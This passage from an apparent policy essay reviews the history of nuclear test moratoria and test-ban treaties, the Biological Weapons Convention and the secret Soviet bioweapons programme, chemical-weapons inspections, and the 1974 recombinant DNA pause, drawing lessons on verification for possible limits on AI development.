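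### A pause without a treaty

Concern about fallout created the pressure to halt testing. The three countries exploded 231 weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In 1954 the American test Bravo, a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one crewman's death. President Dwight Eisenhower also worried about his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council that May. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted more tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

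At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put Washington under pressure to respond. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists should first work out whether anyone could police a ban. The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Eight countries sent experts, but Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, calls the meeting in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

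The next day, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. He would extend the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress. All three countries hurried through more tests before the negotiations opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union carried on for a few days afterwards. Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped.

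The moratorium was therefore a set of parallel announcements that any of the three governments could withdraw. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower weakened the American one by declaring the United States free to resume testing, promising only to give notice first. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

### The dispute over underground tests

The Geneva negotiators spent more than three years trying to turn the pause into a treaty, and verification was the main obstacle. Seismometers outside a country can record an underground explosion, but in 1958 scientists could not always tell one from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the site of any doubtful event. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over these visits and most of the staff at the control posts to come from the host country. The Baruch Plan had run into similar trouble twelve years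 earlier.

New American data then suggested that the Geneva experts had badly underestimated the difficulty of identifying underground tests. Burr and Montford note that the data were misleading, but nobody knew that at the time. Critics of the ban also worked out ways to cheat. One, called decoupling, was to explode the bomb inside a large underground chamber. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, explains the principle in a press release about its own research (NNSA, 2026). A bomb in a large cavity passes far less of its shock wave to the ground than one packed tightly into rock, so a large explosion looks like a small one.

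Some American officials were willing to accept an imperfect verification system. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, thought a fair chance of getting caught would be enough to deter cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system that nobody could cheat. By spring 1960 the negotiators had nevertheless agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, with a moratorium on those. They hoped to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium at a summit in Paris in May, but lost that chance after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May.

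Under President John Kennedy, the main dispute was over the number of inspections. The United States usually asked for 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew even that in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. By then Kennedy was prepared to consider six or even five, if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work. The two sides were only a few inspections apart, but Khrushchev objected to having any foreign inspectors in the country because, as he explained in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Americans had hoped from the start that inspections would open up Soviet society. Both sides saw that inspectors would learn about more than seismic events, which gave Khrushchev a reason to resist even honest inspections.

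### September 1961

Khrushchev decided in July 1961 to resume testing and announced it to a special meeting at the Kremlin. Andrei Sakharov, the hydrogen bomb designer, was the only person there to object openly, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would teach the Soviet Union little and would damage international security. Khrushchev was under pressure from his military and in a confrontation with the West over Berlin. Moscow radio announced the decision at the end of August, and Time reported that the first bomb went off 49 hours later. About 45 explosions followed in 65 days, including the largest anyone has set off.

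Nobody could have organised such a series in a few weeks. In minutes printed in the State Department volume *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Scoville estimated that the Soviet Union had been arranging the logistics since the spring and that the main build-up in the Arctic had begun in July. He thought its weapons designers had been working hard since 1958. The United States had meanwhile dismantled much of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific.

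The Soviet preparations did not break the moratorium, because the three governments had promised only to stop test explosions. Each year of the pause left designers with more untested ideas, so the reward for resuming grew. American officials at the same meeting recognised that a formal treaty would have had the same defect, since it would not stop either side from preparing for the next series of tests.

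Kennedy and Macmillan at first offered to give up atmospheric tests if Khrushchev would do the same, but Khrushchev refused. The United States resumed testing underground in mid-September and in the atmosphere the following spring. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that British ministers were very reluctant to join in, and that neither their military nor their atomic scientists pressed hard for it. They agreed anyway, and let the Americans use Christmas Island in the Pacific. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In January 1963 Kennedy postponed some tests in Nevada while talks went on, but in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) he ruled out ever "again accepting an indefinite moratorium".

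The lack of verification only partly explains why the moratorium failed. The Soviet Union broke it openly, so inspectors would not have been needed to discover the breach. But the quarrel over verification kept the pause from becoming a treaty, so Khrushchev had little to repudiate.

### The 1963 treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments keener to reach an agreement. Khrushchev had long rejected a treaty that left out underground tests, but he accepted one in July 1963. American, British and Soviet representatives signed it 21 days after talks opened in Moscow, according to the diplomats' oral history project ADST (2016). The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It leaves out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree how to check for them. The treaty does not provide for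 inspectors and has little need for them, because other countries can detect the fallout and blast from a banned test without entering the testing country's territory.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric testing, but some underground explosions leaked. In 1970 the American test Baneberry threw radioactive dust 8,000 feet into the air, and Soviet tests caused what American officials called "technical violations". National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a gentlemen's agreement that neither superpower would publicly criticise the other over such cases. That tolerance probably helped the treaty, because both sides could tell an accident from a decision to cheat.

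Keeping the treaty required little sacrifice from the superpowers. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it on condition that underground testing continued, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than they had before. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty was a success for public health and that it made the nuclear arms race easier to run by making underground tests routine. The treaty also failed to bind the countries that most wanted to test in the atmosphere. France did so until 1974 and China until 1980.

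A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. It then stalled in the US Senate amid accusations that the Soviet Union was cheating, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The accusations rested largely on a mistake about geology. Hard rock at the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked bigger than they were. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests on site, and the Senate approved the treaty two years later. Poor verification can make a country that is keeping an agreement appear to be cheating, which is nearly as damaging as failing to catch real cheating.

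### The comprehensive ban and how monitoring works

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, the year the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, however small, but it can take effect only after 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, and the United States, China, India and several others have not. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that the treaty had nonetheless reached 179 ratifications by September 2026, and describes the big powers' restraint since the 1990s as a voluntary moratorium.

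Countries have observed the test ban far better than its legal status would suggest. Governments carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996. Since then, only India and Pakistan (both in 1998) and North Korea (six times between 2006 and 2017) have openly tested.

Violators of a test ban are much easier to catch now than in 1958. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which sends out strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively more of the slower waves that travel along the surface. To tell the two apart, seismologists compare the strength of the compression and surface waves. They also estimate the depth of the source, since most earthquakes begin far deeper than anyone can bury a bomb.

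The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, about nine-tenths of which are already working. Of the 321, 170 take seismic measurements. Others record low-frequency sound in the air and the oceans, or sample the air for radioactive particles and for xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test and show that the explosion was nuclear. The stations detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton. Instruments abroad cannot detect the training of an AI model in this way, so an AI treaty would need some other method of checking compliance.

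The pause in testing that began in the 1990s has lasted ten times as long as the first one, which collapsed. Neither had a treaty in force, which suggests that a treaty is not essential. One reason the current pause has lasted is that a state testing a weapon of any size would have to expect monitoring to expose it within hours. The established nuclear powers also need tests less than they did, because they have data from earlier explosions and can study their weapons with computer models and with experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. On this view, the United States has the most to lose from a return to testing. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among specialists that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up.

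The unverified test pause of 1958–1961 broke down within three years, while limits that outsiders could check lasted for decades. But the lasting limits also restricted less, or came when their members had less to gain from breaking them. The contrast is therefore limited evidence that verification makes a ban last, and it doesn't show how long a verifiable ban would survive if one party badly wanted what it banned.

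### Why so few countries built the bomb

Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* show that American officials saw a test ban from the beginning as a way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Four countries had tested the bomb by 1961. In March 1963 Kennedy said that in the 1970s the United States might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had it. More than sixty years later, nine countries have it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

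The 1963 treaty did little to stop China, the country Kennedy feared most. His advisers hoped the treaty would isolate China, and they discussed joint military action with Moscow against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The broader Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries that had not exploded a nuclear weapon by the start of 1967 promise never to acquire one and agree to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they get access to nuclear technology for peaceful use, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its extent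 only after the 1991 Gulf War.

It is hard to say how much of the difference between 25 and nine is due to the treaty. Kennedy was arguing for a policy and may have chosen alarming numbers. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build their own weapons. Even so, many more than nine countries could have built the bomb, and the "built anyway" claim does not easily explain why they didn't. Sweden and South Africa stopped working on the bomb at very different stages.

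Sweden began military research on nuclear weapons in 1945. It had uranium, able physicists and a reactor programme that could have supplied plutonium, and in the 1950s its supreme commander asked for the bomb as protection against the Soviet Union. The governing Social Democrats were divided, with the party's women's federation leading the opposition. In 1958 the government compromised by refusing to fund weapons design but paying for research on protection against nuclear attack, which was broad enough to keep the option of a bomb open. The delay allowed opinion to shift. Officers realised that a bomb would take money from their aircraft and conventional forces. Strategists came to think that a Soviet attack on Sweden would be part of a wider war that would involve the United States anyway, and that a Swedish bomb might only make the country a target. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation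 Treaty in 1968 and wound up the remaining research within a few years.

Sweden is a difficult case for the competition claim. It was capable of building nuclear weapons but stopped pursuing them while a hostile power nearby was free to continue, and it suffered no serious loss. The main qualification is that Sweden expected to benefit from another country's bombs.

South Africa built nuclear weapons and then gave them up. By the end of the 1980s its apartheid government had secretly built six bombs and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered engineers to dismantle them. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in 1993. He said the weapons had been meant to deter Soviet-backed forces in the region. When he gave the order, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and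 the bombs had become an obstacle to ending his country's isolation. Many observers suspect that he also did not want a future black-majority government to inherit them. Inspectors compared production records with the stock of enriched uranium and found no sign that any was missing. South Africa kept the uranium, though, and its engineers still knew how to build the bombs.

These governments gave up the bomb because they decided it no longer served their interests, and inspectors then gave others reason to believe they had done so. Neither was in a close race with a rival about to build the bomb.

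### Testing limits in late 2026

The moratorium of the 1990s is under more strain than at any time since it began. On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. As Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, and later statements from the administration did not settle whether he meant explosions or missile flights. A week later President Putin said that Russia would keep its obligations under the comprehensive test ban treaty but would respond if the United States or another member carried out a full test, according to Zakharova (2026), in *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*, a report by a Russian state outlet. By the end of November 2026 none of the big powers had announced a nuclear explosion.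 The United States set off a blast under the Nevada desert that September, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of decoupled tests.

The United States says that China carried out such a test in June 2020, with a force of ten tons of TNT. China calls the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing, Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. At the UN in October, Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, repeated the accusation and argued that nobody can verify a ban on explosions of every size. The invitation to his talk described the norm against testing as "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

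Yeaw is partly right. The designers of the monitoring system aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, a hundred times the size of the alleged Chinese one. In 1963 negotiators had banned only tests they could detect, but in 1996 they banned explosions of any size, including small ones like those now in dispute, which the instruments cannot reliably detect. But a weapons designer learns much less from a ten-ton explosion than from a full test, and resuming full tests because small ones are hard to detect would abandon a limit that monitors can check. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States made a more sensible proposal, for talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on how to detect tests of any size. The Arms Control Association considers the prospects for these talks murky.

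Limits on the number of weapons have fared worse. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. When it expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no such limit for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and no talks were under way when the six months ended, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

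On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention testing. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. The 1963 treaty remains in force, so if the United States or Russia resumed nuclear testing, it would have to test underground.

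## The ban on biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease or natural poisons among an enemy, and he asked for nothing in return. Within three years governments had agreed a treaty banning all biological weapons, which Joy later took as his model. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history.

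### Why Nixon gave them up

The American programme had not failed. By 1969 the military had accepted seven agents for use and could produce them in bulk at a plant in Arkansas (Davis, 1999, *Nuclear blindness*). But Nixon's advisers doubted that a commander would ever want them. Victims take days to fall ill, so the weapons cannot stop an attack, and their effects depend on the weather. Nixon called the consequences of using them "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it needed no biological weapons to retaliate.

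Cost mattered mainly because other countries could make the weapons cheaply. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" that would let hostile poor countries offset the American nuclear arsenal. According to the article, Nixon wanted other governments to conclude that biological weapons weren't worth the effort. The article calls that message misleading, because secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. Nixon also had a political reason to act. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that he was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

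Nixon's decision was narrow. Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded it, required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately. The United States kept its chemical weapons as a deterrent and continued research on defence against biological attack. It destroyed its biological weapons over the next few years, with journalists watching, and nobody has shown that it resumed making them.

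The US decision to give up biological weapons is stronger evidence against the competition claim than Sweden's decision not to build the bomb. The United States already had working weapons and gave them up while the Soviet Union was free to continue its own programme. The Soviet Union did continue, yet the United States suffered no serious loss. The US nuclear arsenal made the decision much easier, and a country without such a substitute would have taken a greater risk.

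### A treaty without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their possession, and many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty to ban the weapons themselves. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together but dropped this condition in 1971. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

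Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up weapons and equipment for delivering them. The convention separates legal from illegal work by its purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous organism to make a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. This wording has kept the ban up to date, since it covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. It also makes violations hard to recognise, because the same equipment and processes serve both purposes (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

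The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members, including Russia and before it the Soviet Union, has a veto. Britain's early draft would have had the UN investigate reported use of biological weapons, but the two superpowers left this out. The Soviet Union objected to foreign inspectors, as it had in the talks on nuclear testing. The Americans had already decided to disarm, so they lost nothing by accepting other countries' promises, even if nobody could check them. They also thought the weapons had little military value, in which case a cheat would gain little. That would have been a reasonable bet if Soviet generals had agreed, but they thought the weapons were useful.

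### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. By the late 1960s the programme was stagnating, and some officers thought that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the leadership decided to rebuild the programme around genetic engineering, just as the United States was ending its own. The official documents are still secret, so *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) pieces together the reasons from former scientists, none of whom was senior enough to have taken part in the decision.

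In his account, much of the impetus came from civilian scientists. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and leading biologists wanted money to catch up. They were not especially interested in weapons, but they knew that a military justification would get them the money. The most influential was Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, whom the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, listened to. The biologists found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and wanted to save it. The army also saw possible uses in a war with the United States or with China, whose much larger population worried Soviet planners.

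Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were cheating. The KGB told the programme's scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. He complained afterwards about the "superficiality" of the visit. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended but may not have passed this on. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for the weapons they wanted. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg conclude in their history that the false belief at least contributed to an increase in Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book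 details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

Competition was therefore part of the motive, even though the United States had already given up its programme. Inspections might have made it harder for Soviet officials to deny the American withdrawal, but they might not have changed the decision, since the biologists and generals who wanted the programme would still have wanted it. The ban also made cheating more attractive in one respect, because countries that trusted the treaty had less reason to prepare defences. Zilinskas argues that Soviet planners valued weapons that no adversary knew about or could defend against.

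The Soviet government created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology and drug business, though genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of its activity. Davis, who had worked on the subject for British defence intelligence, estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people across 52 sites at its height, and that the Ministry of Defence employed another 15,000 in its own laboratories. Some of the sites were only workshops, garages or cover operations. The first 15 years cost at least 1.5 billion roubles, which was a lot for biology but modest compared with the cost of nuclear weapons.

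### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

In early April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. They lived or worked near a military laboratory called Compound 19. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how staff there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, so spores escaped for several hours.

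The exact death toll is unknown and will probably remain so, because the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet reports gave 66 deaths among 96 cases, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The National Security Archive puts the toll at 68 or more.

Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. When the United States publicly raised the possibility of a weapons accident in 1980, some of its allies and several independent experts thought the evidence was thin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). Their doubts were understandable, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from them. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of a violation every year, Moscow denied it each time, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Russian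 and American researchers traced the outbreak to the laboratory only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when they could interview survivors and see public health records, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

The ban had no inspectors, so Western governments needed to do more intelligence work than before. Davis writes that after 1972 they instead closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let experts retire. Even after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous". Davis blames this neglect on both the treaty and a fixation on nuclear weapons.

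### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Two defectors exposed the Soviet programme, which the treaty had been unable to do. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Until then, the Soviet Union had kept most of it hidden for well over a decade, even though tens of thousands of people worked in it. In January 1991, British and American experts made a first, secret visit to Biopreparat sites. Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), defected to the United States in 1992.

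Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In a newspaper interview in May 1992, he admitted that military work had caused the outbreak. According to Yeltsin, the KGB chief had asked the defence minister to close the laboratory, but the military moved the work to another region. He also acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, and ordered the work to stop.

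Yeltsin had less control over the military than the announcement suggested. In September 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States access to the programme's laboratories, but the Ministry of Defence never let them into its own institutes. Zilinskas reports that Russia withdrew the admission after Vladimir Putin came to power and has since maintained that the Soviet work was purely defensive. *Russia Biological Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, says there is considerable uncertainty about how much of the old capability Russia has dismantled. The US government still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme.

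Iraq also signed the convention in 1972, but did not ratify it until 1991. It began secret work by 1974 and, by its own account, had filled missile warheads and bombs by the end of 1990, though it did not use them in the Gulf War. After Iraq's defeat, UN inspectors arrived with far greater powers than any arms control treaty provides. They still failed to find the offensive programme quickly, and Iraq admitted to it only in 1995. In 1999, Davis wrote that the inspectors had no confidence that the programme was over, but American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in the early 1990s and abandoned the programme by 1996.

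### The failure of the 2001 protocol

The Soviet and Iraqi cases persuaded many members that the convention needed checks on compliance. Members began negotiating a protocol in 1995. The draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. It would also have allowed a new international body to investigate suspicious sites.

In July 2001 the United States refused to support the draft, and the talks stopped. American officials argued that a country that cheated could hide weapons work in a legitimate laboratory or an undeclared one, and that inspectors would rarely find it. They also argued that the visits might expose the secrets of American drug companies and biological defence research, so inspections would mainly harm countries that kept the treaty.

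The American argument holds up well for a small hidden laboratory but much less well for anything like Biopreparat. A government would have struggled to give inspectors a plausible civilian explanation for 52 sites with so little civilian output. As Christopher Herter argued about nuclear tests, a fair chance of getting caught may be enough to deter a government. But Davis reports that the leaders of the Soviet programme expected more intrusive arms control and planned small, mobile production facilities that inspectors could not identify. Advances in biotechnology have since made small facilities more capable. Fluegel describes the convention as in effect "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings" and reports that some experts now think real verification may be impossible.

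### The talks in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification again in a working group on strengthening the convention. In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel saw this as a rare opportunity because the United States had resisted such proposals for decades, but he did not expect AI to solve the verification problem.

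Little came of the idea. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a long-standing observer of the convention, reports that the United States submitted no paper explaining it. In December 2025 American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva and listed many uses for AI, such as helping governments fill in forms and screening DNA orders. The senior official there returned to verification measures only at the end of the speech and did not connect them to AI. The working group failed to finish its report that month, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed.

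The group met again in February and August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the August session day by day. By the end of it, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, but that figure overstates how close they were, because the agreement was provisional and any country could still block the whole report. Russia and Iran had raised most of the objections in recent sessions, while the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. Countries also disagreed, as they long had, about exports, with some wanting easier access to biological materials and equipment and others wanting to keep the right to refuse sales that might help someone make weapons. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that five negotiating days were left.

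Those five days began on 7 December with a warning from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that AI could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). If the delegates succeed, a conference in 2027 can set up one body to follow developments in science and another to promote cooperation. A further working group would consider what verification measures might be possible. Fifty-four years after countries began signing the convention, its members have still not agreed on whether to negotiate inspections.

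### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, bans a comparable class of weapons and has the checks that the biological treaty lacks. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit the sites. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors monitored their destruction, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed its last stocks.

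This is one of the largest acts of disarmament in history, and inspections probably made it possible, because each country could see that the others were destroying their weapons too. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones, because armies need them by the tonne and large stocks and factories are hard to hide. A small biological sample can be grown into a large quantity when needed.

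The inspections did not stop smaller breaches. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed all of its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the fatal poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*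 (2026).

The OPCW could at least establish facts. It confirmed the identity of the Salisbury poison within six weeks, whereas the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak stayed in dispute for 13 years. But it could do little to punish a powerful member. Syria lost its vote in the organisation and Russia lost its seat on the executive council, while Russia's veto protected both from the UN Security Council. The Security Council has been no more useful for the biological treaty. Russia is the only treaty member ever to have lodged a formal complaint there. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories, and the council rejected its request for an investigation.

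### Did the biological ban fail?

One reading of this history is that a treaty with no way to check compliance restrained only the countries that intended to comply. The United States disarmed, while the Soviet Union used the treaty as cover for a programme many times larger than the one the Americans had given up. Western governments became less vigilant until defectors showed them their mistake. If a major war had broken out in the 1980s, the countries that had complied might have faced weapons they had no defence against.

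More optimistic observers point to the countries that never built biological weapons. CBW Events notes that the weapons did not become widespread, although many commentators had feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. The Soviet Union also gained very little from cheating. No one has shown that it ever used the weapons in a war, and, as Zilinskas points out, it could not use them as a deterrent because it had to keep them secret. It spent money on the programme for decades, and an accident in the programme killed dozens of Soviet citizens. Russia first admitted the violations and then denied them.

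Both readings are partly right, but the optimistic one needs two qualifications. We know about the Soviet programme mainly because a few people defected, so the absence of evidence against other countries is only moderately reassuring. It is also hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the ban and how much from the weapons' drawbacks. Most governments may have stayed away because they saw little use for slow and unpredictable weapons, as Nixon's advisers did. If so, the treaty confirmed a choice they would have made anyway, and it is a poor guide to a technology that offers its owners large and immediate benefits.

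The evidence that the ban made matters worse is also limited. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme for more than 40 years before the treaty, and its biologists and generals had reasons to expand it that did not depend on the ban. If the United States had kept its own weapons, the Soviet programme would probably have grown anyway, and Soviet officials could have pointed to a real American programme to justify it. The treaty failed most clearly by giving neither side a reliable way to learn what the other was doing. The Americans could not prove that the Soviet Union was cheating, and Soviet officials who wanted a larger programme could keep claiming that the United States was cheating.

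## Pauses in biology: recombinant DNA, dangerous viruses, human gene editing and mirror life

Biologists have several times asked one another to hold back from experiments that some of them wanted to do. In 1974 they put off some work in genetic engineering until they had agreed on safety rules. Since 2015 most have refused to help create gene-edited children, with one known breach. Mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, is not yet possible, and many biologists have now agreed not to make it. Joy hoped that scientists' consciences would restrain them, and these cases are evidence of whether they do in peacetime.

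### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists warned him that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much simpler method, and other laboratories asked Cohen for the ring of DNA it used. He sent it only to researchers who promised not to use it for the most worrying combinations of genes.

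In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The group advised only caution about other animal DNA. They also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow, so the pause had a planned end.

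No one has found a laboratory that broke the halt in the seven months before the meeting. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid for much of the work, and Britain's Medical Research Council told its own scientists to comply. Anyone who defied the request would have risked their grants and reputation. Scientists also lost little by waiting, because they compete to be first and their rivals were waiting too. There was no biotechnology industry to object, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, started in 1976. The companies that develop frontier AI raise most of their money privately, so no public funder has similar power over them.

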